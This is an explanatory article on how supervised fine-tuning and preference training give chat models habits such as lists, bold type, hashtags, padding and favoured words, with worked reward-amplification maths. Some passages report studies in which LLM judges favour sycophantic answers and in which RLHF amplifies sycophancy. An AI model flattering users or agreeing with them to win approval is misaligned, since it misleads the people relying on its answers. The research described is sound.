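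The model trained on the long answers often began correctly and then continued with invented facts. The one trained on the short answers was more concise, invented less, and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, although its answers had less depth. People wrote the LIMA answers, so human-written examples can also cause this kind of padding. An expert on a forum writes at length because they have a lot to say, and the fine-tuned model copies the length even when it lacks the knowledge to fill it.

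### Copying another model's style

The imitation problem gets worse when a language model writes the examples, as is now usual. *SCAR* (2024) reports that answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo often share one structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while human answers vary more. A large training set of such model-written answers therefore repeats the same few habits.

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT show how easily style transfers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

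One example question in the paper is how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another. ChatGPT's answer has an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that starts with "Overall". The imitator's answer also has all three, but its list of differences is entirely wrong. The crowd workers presumably missed such errors because the answers looked like they were written by someone who knew the subject.

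Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, provide the cleanest test of the effect of examples alone. They trained a classifier to tell which of five commercial chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It was still right 73.1 per cent of the time when they replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only the markdown, so much of the signal was in the layout.

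They then used the classifier on models they had fine-tuned themselves. In one experiment they trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the other experiment they trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The classifier told these copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

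Two different base models wrote alike after fine-tuning on the same examples, and changing the examples made two copies of one base model write differently. Neither experiment used preference data. The accuracy figures don't show which habits changed, though, and a classifier can detect patterns that no reader would notice.

A model fine-tuned on another model's answers can pick up some of its grammar along with the content. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the answers of five larger "teacher" models. A simple classifier then picked the right teacher roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It used only short sequences of parts of speech in the copies' output, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. The classifier was still wrong too often to prove where any one model came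 from.

Such traces can survive later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied two small Qwen models trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, along with twelve descendants that other groups had made by training those two further. For ten of the twelve, the further training used rewards or self-play and no new answers from R1. Working only from the models' output, and again using patterns of parts of speech, Jang and colleagues matched all twelve to R1 on each of four sets of prompts. The same method did not match the original Qwen base models to R1.

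Jang and colleagues also tracked thirteen other models across training checkpoints. The teacher's patterns appeared as soon as the developer had trained on the teacher's answers, and they remained at every later checkpoint. This is roughly what one would expect from the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its style at the end of supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test, however, they found that more supervised fine-tuning could completely hide an earlier teacher's patterns. Their measure covers grammar and doesn't directly track bullets or "delve". Those habits probably survive reinforcement learning too, but this study didn't test that.

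If a student model picks up the style of the teacher model that wrote its training data, using several teachers should make its output more varied. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, report that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several source models does preserve more variety. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher and the student take turns writing each training example. The teacher supplies the tokens that carry the reasoning and the student supplies the stylistic ones, so the student can learn the reasoning without the teacher's style. Mixing sources would do little about a habit that all the available teachers share, such as overusing "tapestry", but the second method could still keep it out if the student didn't already have it.

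### The Zephyr hashtags

Hashtags are a good test case because they are easy to spot and rarely belong in a chat answer. In *Language model adds hashtags at the end of responses*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), a user of the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta reported that its answers sometimes ended in "#gpt3 #llm #ai". Answers about history ended in "#lovehistory #aihistory". The user's standing instructions to the model included a request not to use "#" symbols.

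According to Hugging Face's documentation for the model, *zephyr-7b-beta*, its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a base model, on a filtered version of UltraChat, the same ChatGPT dialogues that Sun and colleagues used. They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with language models' answers that GPT-4 had ranked.

Either stage could have produced the hashtags. Some UltraChat dialogues may contain social media posts that ChatGPT wrote on request, and the model may have learned from them to add hashtags where they don't belong. GPT-4 may also have ranked answers with hashtags above answers without them.

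DPO could also have had a less direct effect. According to the documentation, the average log-probability of held-out answers that GPT-4 preferred fell during this stage, from about −254 near the start to about −299 at the end. For the rejected answers it fell further, from about −259 to about −340. DPO rewards only the gap between the two, so the training was working by that measure. But the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so the probability these answers lost went to text outside the pairs. Nobody has shown that any of it went to hashtags.

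The user's instructions may also have led to the hashtags. The user told the model that it was an LLM using GPT technology, asked for a friendly tone and allowed emojis. Two of the hashtags, "#gpt3" and "#llm", match that description, and a friendly message with emojis looks a lot like a social media post, which a base model would tend to finish with hashtags. The one person who replied guessed that mentioning the symbol had made the model more likely to use it.

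A single forum report can't establish what caused the hashtags, and the user didn't say how often they appeared or what generation settings were used. A proper investigation would search UltraChat for answers that end in hashtags, then run the same questions through the model before and after DPO, with and without the user's instructions. If the hashtags appeared before DPO, the preference stage could not have started them. The prompt would be the more likely trigger if they disappeared when the instructions were removed.

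### When an answer doesn't stop

Stray text after an answer can also come from a technical fault. A chat model ends an answer with a special end token, and the software should then stop generating. In *getting messy response (response includes #)* (2023), narenzen reported rows of "#" characters in the output of MPT-7B-Instruct, a chat model from MosaicML. Another user reported that a related model gave a good answer and then "a ton of '#' characters".

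The cause was in the users' own code. They hadn't specified which token marks the end of an answer, so the generation function kept generating text up to the length limit. Their code also stripped special tokens from the displayed text, which hid where the answer had ended. A user who passed the end token's ID to the function no longer got the extra characters.

In that case the model had learned to stop and the software ignored it, but a model can also fail to learn the end token. Supervised fine-tuning normally trains the model to predict this token after the last word of each example. If a developer leaves the token out of the examples or the loss, no training step makes it more probable after a complete answer. This can happen by accident when a program uses the same token to end answers and to pad short examples to a standard length, then excludes all padding from the loss.

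A model trained in this way keeps writing as a base model would, adding whatever tends to follow similar text on the web. It might add another question after a forum answer, or a row of hashtags after a cheerful sign-off. This looks like a bad stylistic habit to a reader, but changing the preference data wouldn't fix it.

The raw tokens, including special tokens, show which fault is present. If the hashtags come after an end token, the software should have stopped sooner. If they come before the end token, the model produced them as part of its answer. If there is no end token and the output runs to the length limit, the model probably hasn't learned to stop. The Zephyr answers the user quoted break off after two or three hashtags on the topic of the conversation, which looks more like part of an answer than runaway output, although the user may have shortened the quotations.

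### Hashtags, emojis and links in social posts

Hashtags are normal in social media posts, so the test there is whether a model uses more of them than people do. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, collected 11,000 tweets on 11 contentious topics, all from before March 2022. They had four chat models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama 3 models) write tweets on the same topics. They also fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 real tweets from 2019 and had each one write tweets again.

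To compare the two groups they used the rank-biserial correlation. For one human tweet and one machine tweet picked at random, it is

$$R = P(\text{machine has more}) - P(\text{human has more})$$

A value of 1 means that every machine tweet has more of the feature than every human tweet, and 0 means that neither group tends to have more. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Feature | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
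|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o vastly overuses emojis and somewhat overuses hashtags. Dawkins and colleagues describe the same general pattern in the released chat models as a group: longer tweets, too many hashtags and emojis, and few links or mentions. The overuse therefore isn't limited to one company's training.

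After fine-tuning, GPT-4o used fewer hashtags than people did, which may be due to the choice of tweets. The training tweets were on random topics, but the human tweets used for comparison were about subjects such as #MeToo and the Women's March, where hashtags were part of the campaign. The model may have learned the ordinary rate of hashtag use, which would be lower than the rate in the comparison tweets.

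The lack of a page to share can't fully explain why the models produced so few links. A person who posts a link usually has a page to share, while the models had only a description of a topic and a stance, so any address they added would have been a guess. But the fine-tuned version had no page either, and it produced links at almost the human rate. Chat training may also discourage made-up addresses, in which case fine-tuning on tweets brought them back along with a natural style. A count of links doesn't show whether any of them work.

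Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours per model and cost between 3 cents and 26 dollars. In a separate test, people asked whether a tweet came from a person or from the fine-tuned GPT-4o were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. At most a few thousand examples were enough to replace the released model's style, at least for one short and very uniform kind of text.

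### The effect of the chat format

During fine-tuning, a chat template places the same special tokens before every example answer to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Because these tokens precede only assistant answers, the model could learn to write in the assistant's style whenever they appear, whatever the user has asked for. The evidence that the tokens reduce variety is mostly indirect.

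Milička and colleagues found one sign of it in the largest Llama 3.1. Given a passage without an instruction, the base version continued it in a similar style. The instruct version needed an instruction to continue the text, and on some passages it failed completely. Those failures had almost the same score on two of the six stylistic scales. The two versions differ in their weights as well as the prompt format, so the format may not be responsible.

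In another comparison, they kept the weights fixed and ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with two different prompts. One was a short instruction to continue the text, and the other was the long system prompt (standing instructions from the company) that ChatGPT used in November 2023. The long prompt changed the style a great deal, and by a similar amount in every genre. It made GPT-3.5 Turbo's writing more like that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like its own writing with the short instruction. Both runs used the chat format, so the comparison shows the effect of the words inside the template, not of its special tokens. The measured change is in style, which isn't necessarily a loss of variety.

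The context can have the same effect on a model with no chat training. Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three fixed example questions with answers. Each answer acknowledged the question, went through a list of points and ended with a summary. With only this prompt, the stronger base models produced answers that scored as well as or better than those of their fine-tuned versions.

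## Do people and automatic judges prefer lists, links and long answers?

Examples can teach a model a habit, but preference training strengthens it only if judges tend to choose answers that have it. It's hard to tell from ordinary preference data whether they do, because an answer with a list is often longer than the alternative and may come from a better model. Two research teams therefore built counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. They found that automatic judges and people do prefer the formatting itself, although people usually reject a longer version that only adds words.

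### Winning and losing answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first examined existing preference data from Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors see two chat models' answers to their question and vote for the better one. In nearly 50,000 of these votes, the winning answers were 20 per cent longer than the losing ones, averaging 192 words against 160. In data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the winner, they were 36 per cent longer, averaging 325 words against 239. The winners in both sets also had more bold type, lists, exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure".

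Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favours links and emojis, and that people don't. The evidence on links is thin. Links appeared in 1.20 per cent of the answers that Arena visitors chose and 1.08 per cent of those they rejected, a gap of only about 60 answers. GPT-4's choices in AlpacaEval show a larger gap in the same direction, 1.58 against 1.32 per cent. People may be indifferent to links or like them slightly.

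The two sets don't allow a fair comparison of people and GPT-4 as judges. Every AlpacaEval pair compares some model's answer with one from GPT-4, so GPT-4 was often judging its own style. The judging criteria may also matter. In UltraFeedback, the data behind Zephyr's preference training, GPT-4 scored each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the winners were only 13 per cent longer than the losers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influences the result less when the criteria are specific. That is plausible, but the sets also differ in their prompts and competing models.

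### Removing one feature at a time

For the controlled test, the team had seven open chat models answer questions from Chatbot Arena. For each of six features, they made 200 pairs, each consisting of an answer with the feature and the same answer with only that feature removed. A judge's score is the percentage of pairs in which it chose the version with the feature, plus half the percentage of ties. A judge that ignored the feature would score about 50.

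| Judge | Bold | List | Link | Emoji | Exclamation mark | "Sure" opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 88.75 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 84.75 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 | 34.5 | 28.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six features. For bold type, it chose the bold version in 80 per cent of pairs and the plain version in 1 per cent, and called the rest ties. Its preference for lists was the weakest. In the paper's breakdown, it chose the list version in 44.5 per cent of pairs and called 53 per cent ties. Those figures give a score of 71, so the published score of 75.75 may be a little too high.

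The result for links is more worrying, because GPT-4 Turbo never chose the version without the link. A link is worth having if it leads to a useful page, but a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether the page exists. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for sentences from reliable publications that contained the words "There are great options". The losing answer declined to quote and offered a summary. The winning answer supplied two quotations, credited to *The Guardian* and *Forbes*, but gave no web address or date, so a reader couldn't easily trace either one.

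The other three judges in the table are open models that developers use to train chat models. All three strongly favoured bold type, but their other preferences mostly differed. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately before combining them, was neutral about lists and preferred answers without links. FsfairX chose the version with emojis in only 15 per cent of pairs. Training a chat model against FsfairX would therefore tend to discourage emojis, while training it on GPT-4 Turbo's choices would tend to encourage them.

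A judge's preferences sometimes match its training data. In FsfairX's data, emojis and exclamation marks were no more common in winning answers than in losing ones, and FsfairX doesn't favour them. The match is weaker for Zephyr, which can also act as a judge because it is a DPO model. It favoured exclamation marks with a score of 72, although in its training data, UltraFeedback, they were slightly less common in the winning answers (22.5 per cent) than in the losing ones (24.0 per cent).

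Format can also outweigh content. When asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts with the sun 22 degrees above the horizon, two models gave the same correct figure, about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold type to it and changed nothing else. They chose this case as an illustration and don't report how often such reversals happen.

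Only models took this test. What Zhang and colleagues report about people comes from the voting data, where format, length and quality vary together.

### Padding, structure and jargon

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gave counterfactual pairs to people as well as models. It tested five features, with 100 questions for each: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with them) and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used mostly research questions about language technology, which call for specific answers.

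To make each pair, GPT-4o answered the question, rewrote the answer to amplify one feature (for example, making it longer while changing "nothing else"), and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The test compares only the two rewrites, because a rewriting model tends to make other changes as well, such as smoothing an awkward sentence. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those changes with the effect of the feature. Since both versions were rewritten, the side effects should roughly cancel.

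They may not cancel completely. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about exercise becomes one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and cortisol, which adds jargon and some new detail as well as length.

For four of the features, paid participants in Britain and the United States judged the pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was about.

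Two measures summarise the results. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the amplified version in pair $i$ and 0 if it prefers the other, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of people. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the amplified version. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as the human majority and still disagree with it on every pair, if each picks the longer version in half of the pairs but in opposite halves. Miscalibration is then 100 per cent. A skew of 50 per cent isn't necessarily ideal, because people may have good reason to prefer one version. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare a model's skew with the human skew.

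The four reward models tested picked the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent, so the reward models didn't particularly favour jargon, but they didn't avoid it as people did. Both the models and people chose the more structured version in about 89.5 per cent of pairs.

Across all five features, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The reward models disagreed most on vagueness and jargon (over 50 per cent) and least on structure (12.6 per cent). Most of the agreement on structure comes from a shared preference for it, and only a little from agreeing about which answers benefit from it. Two judges who each picked the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, without looking at the question, would disagree on only about 19 per cent of pairs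 (2 × 0.895 × 0.105).

The human verdicts on length are not very reliable for individual pairs. The paper's agreement score gives a pair 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. The average for length was 0.719, so only about 16 per cent of those votes were unanimous, compared with 42 per cent for structure. Three different people might often have reached a different majority, so some of the measured disagreement between models and people is noise. The overall human preference for the shorter version is more reliable, because it averages over 89 pairs and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

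The team also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also picked the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people were evenly divided. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the figures may not apply to the newer ones.

The finding on length seems to contradict the Arena votes, in which longer answers won. The likely reason is that longer answers in ordinary use often contain extra content, such as another example, a missing step or a warning. Voters who want it choose the longer answer, so the data show a preference for length. When a rewriter adds words and little else, most people choose the shorter version. A reward model trained on natural data can't easily separate the two cases.

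Structure is different, because people still liked it when the researchers isolated it. The researchers may have enlarged the effect by asking participants to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the answers, which someone reading for their own purposes might not do. The questions were also single sentences from strangers, so the participants never had to use the answers. Still, a preference of 89.5 per cent is too strong to be explained by the instructions alone.

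### From the training data to the reward model

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it won 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4 per cent. Imbalances like these are easy for a reward model to learn, since a list is simpler to detect than a good explanation.

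The researchers then measured the correlation between each feature and the choices on the rewritten pairs, on a scale from −1 (the version with more of the feature always loses) to +1 (it always wins). Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The human average combines opposing preferences, because people favoured structure but tended to reject length and jargon.

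The reward models could have learned to prefer structure and jargon from the imbalance in the training pairs, but the training sample offers no obvious source for their preference for long answers. Length had about the same correlation with human choices in that sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to pick the shorter version. The reward models may have inherited the preference from the models they were trained from, but the study didn't test that.

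### Do raters like "nuanced"?

Single words are harder to test than lists because their effect on a judge is presumably small. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that a chat model uses more often than its base model. They had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue about 10,000 medical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the chat version 51.4 times. For "underscore" as a verb, the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. They attribute the increase mainly to preference training, but the comparison can't establish that because the chat version also went through supervised fine-tuning.

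They therefore asked people directly. Llama's chat model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of about equal length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They left out "delve" and other notorious words that readers might recognise. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten participants were from Africa.

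Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same estimate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The plausible range is therefore roughly 49 to 56 per cent, which includes an even split. They report this result as significant too because they compare the estimate with zero, when they should compare it with 50 per cent.

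The direction may still be right. The favoured version won 54.5 per cent of ratings in pairs without "nuanced", but only 46.6 per cent in pairs with it. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out and put people off, as "delve" now does. They noticed this pattern only after the fact, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, raters may reward elegant words until they recognise them as typical of machine writing.

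The researchers dropped 158 of the 400 participants for failing checks that asked them to click a certain button, and others for answering faster than anyone could read. They kept about half of the possible ratings. A developer who filters less strictly would train a reward model partly on the choices of people who skimmed. Juzek and Ward consider skimming a possible cause of the preference, since a hurried rater might take a scholarly word as a sign of quality. They can't separate the effect of skimming from that of the raters' age or dialect. Juzek has since worked on automating the search for such words, in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026).

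### Typicality bias

Raters may also favour text because it feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base it on findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read statements as truer. In their model, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \epsilon + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

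Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer is and $\epsilon$ is noise. The last term is high when a base model assigns the text high probability, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters give this term.

To estimate $\alpha$, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, grammatical sentence is both more typical and more helpful than a muddled one, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect a sensible preference for clear writing.

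The next step uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With this reward, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, only the power $\gamma$ matters, and any $\gamma$ above 1 makes common answers more common. Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to tell one of two equally good coffee jokes as the other. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and the first joke becomes nearly 11,000 times as likely as the second. This would explain why a chat model tells everyone the same joke.

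That figure is almost certainly too high. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is 0.57/20, which makes $\gamma$ about 1.3 and the ratio about 6 to 1 in favour of the common joke. The bias shrinks further as answers get longer.

Typicality bias also explains sameness better than it explains verbal tics. "Nuanced" was very rare in the base model's abstracts, so a preference for what the base model finds probable is unlikely to explain why the word became more than 80 times as common. Either something else must have made the word attractive, or it must have come from the fine-tuning examples.

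The argument concerns human raters and may not extend to LLM judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training, starting with the base version. Every version wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable. But when the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, according to the best estimates. The study used only ten story prompts, and growth of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most.

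Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length of a story and to which story came first. It also made them worse at judging which text was more creative. An intermediate version of Zephyr chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that earlier studies of finished models did find that judges preferred predictable text, so it is still unclear whether larger models do.

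### The value of a style

If people choose structured answers nine times in ten, a developer could reasonably say that readers want lists. Lambert defends a broader version of this view. He objects to calling RLHF "just style transfer" because style is part of what makes information useful. For example, a retold story can become a new bestseller. He argues that a model that is more fun to use is valuable, whatever its benchmark scores.

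Lambert illustrates the effect with Tülu 3's answers to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model answers in four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, it gives a longer answer with three lists and thirteen bold labels, even though the training method included a length correction. Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar. Readers looking up one challenge of RLHF will find it faster in the second answer, but the first may be better for understanding how the parts fit together.

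Lambert says developers often took chatty styles "way too far", and he credits the success of Llama 3's chat models on Chatbot Arena partly to answers that were more succinct and clever than their rivals'. He contrasts this with Starling Beta, whose answers got longer in training while it climbed ten places on the same site. He thinks the added length helped the people voting. Both cases support the claim that style has value, but neither gives a general reason to prefer longer answers.

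A bias and a preference look the same in the data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chat models, calls the effect of style on open-ended questions "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". Counterfactual pairs can show that a feature caused the choice, but not whether the reader was right to care about it.

Evidence from outside chat supports a preference for length more than for formatting. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts with a detector that estimates, from 0 to 1, how much AI contributed to a text. Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher went with 1.5 per cent more engagement (reactions and comments). Length accounted for about 60 per cent of this association, and fewer links for another 34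 per cent. A post twice as long as the author's others received 24 per cent more engagement.

The visible marks of AI style were associated with lower engagement. Posts with more bulleted lines, more emojis or a hashtag received slightly less when the other features were held constant, and posts with a link received 17 per cent less. Neither controlled study of chat answers tested hashtags, so this is some of the little evidence on how readers respond to them.

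Wu and colleagues point out that their data can't show causation. People may use AI on the posts they care most about, and those might have done well anyway. Reactions are also a weak sign of quality, because posts that ask readers to comment get more comments. The study does show why people keep publishing slop despite complaints, since an author who looks only at engagement sees no penalty.

### Quick votes, expert readers and long-term use

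Most of this evidence comes from people who compare two texts only once. These comparisons are the closest match to how developers collect preference data, and they favour features that are visible at a glance. Lambert observes that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features.

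Expert judgement can give the opposite result, at least for fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), chat models and trained writers imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Experts (28 people from graduate writing programmes) and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages without knowing which were machine-written. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the experts preferred the machine's writing about 27 per cent of the time and the general readers about 57 per cent, as estimated from the reported odds ratios for writing quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar gap of 38.7 percentage points between experts and lay readers.

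The experts marked down passages that an AI detector easily recognised, and features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4 per cent of that effect. The general readers didn't penalise such passages. They also hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the experts), so their average describes few of them individually. Votes like theirs would do little to train a reward model to penalise clichés.

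These experts judged literary prose, and they might not reject a bulleted answer about tax. For practical questions, the best style probably depends on the reader. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews user studies of chatbots and voice assistants and finds that the better setting mostly depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew. In one of those studies, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they were dining with friends, but not when they were alone.

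Long-term use is the least tested of the three. A rare long-term study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and reached the conclusion in its title. A style can therefore have drawbacks that a single comparison would not reveal. But that study varied sycophancy, and none of the studies of lists, bold type or length followed readers for weeks, so the belief that people tire of these habits still rests on complaints.

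## How does a small bias in the reward become a strong habit?

Judges who prefer lists usually choose them only some of the time, but a chat model trained on their choices can end up using lists almost all the time. Much of this increase comes from the training objective, which amplifies the judges' preference.

### How the objective multiplies a preference

Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$. Suppose that answers without a list all score $r$, and answers with a list all score $r + d$. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that contain a list, and $p^*$ the share under the best policy. The formula multiplies $p$ by $\exp((r+d)/\beta)$ and $1-p$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $r$ and leaves

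$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

The odds of a list therefore grow by a factor of $\exp(d/\beta)$.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of $d$. If judges pick the version with a list 77.5 per cent of the time, $d$ is ln(0.775/0.225), or 1.24. Suppose the starting model uses a list in 20 per cent of its answers, or odds of 0.25. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.4 to 0.86, so about 46 per cent of answers have a list. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of more than 230,000, and more than 99.9 per cent of answers have one.

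At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is simply the judges' own odds, 77.5 to 22.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is those odds to the tenth power, as if someone had applied the same preference ten times in a row. Even a weak preference then has a large effect:

| Judges who pick the list | Reward gap $d$ | Share of lists at $\beta = 1$ | Share of lists at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 65% |
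| 60% | 0.41 | 27% | 94% |
| 77.5% | 1.24 | 46% | over 99.9% |

All three rows start from 20 per cent. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is an ordinary value. Zhang and colleagues, who tested how judges react to lists and bold type, used 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for PPO when they trained chat models. But the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

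The result also depends on how often the starting model shows the habit. When optimisation is weak, the change in the share is roughly $(d/\beta)\,p(1-p)$, so the share changes quickly for a habit found in half the answers and hardly changes at first for one found in a thousandth of them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the objective only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so a habit that model never shows can't grow at all. The fine-tuning examples therefore give the model a habit directly and also make it possible for the later stage to amplify it.

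If $d$ is negative, the same formula shrinks the habit. This may be why em dashes disappeared between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Freeburg argues that preference training determines whether such a tendency grows or vanishes, and that raters used to technical writing pushed other models in the opposite direction. Comparing the base and chat versions can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning.

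### When scores vary

Real answers with lists don't all score the same. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) The odds then grow by the ratio of two averages:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{feature}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no feature}\big]}$$

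With weak optimisation, this ratio depends on which group has the higher average reward, but with strong optimisation it depends on which group has the highest-scoring answers, even if they are rare. Suppose that 90% of bulleted answers score 0 and 10% score 3, while every plain answer scores 0.5. The bulleted answers are worse on average, and weak optimisation ($\beta = 10$) makes them slightly less common. Strong optimisation ($\beta = 1$) makes them more common, because the few that score 3 count for about 20 times as much as those that score 0. A developer who checks only the average reward for bullets could miss this increase.

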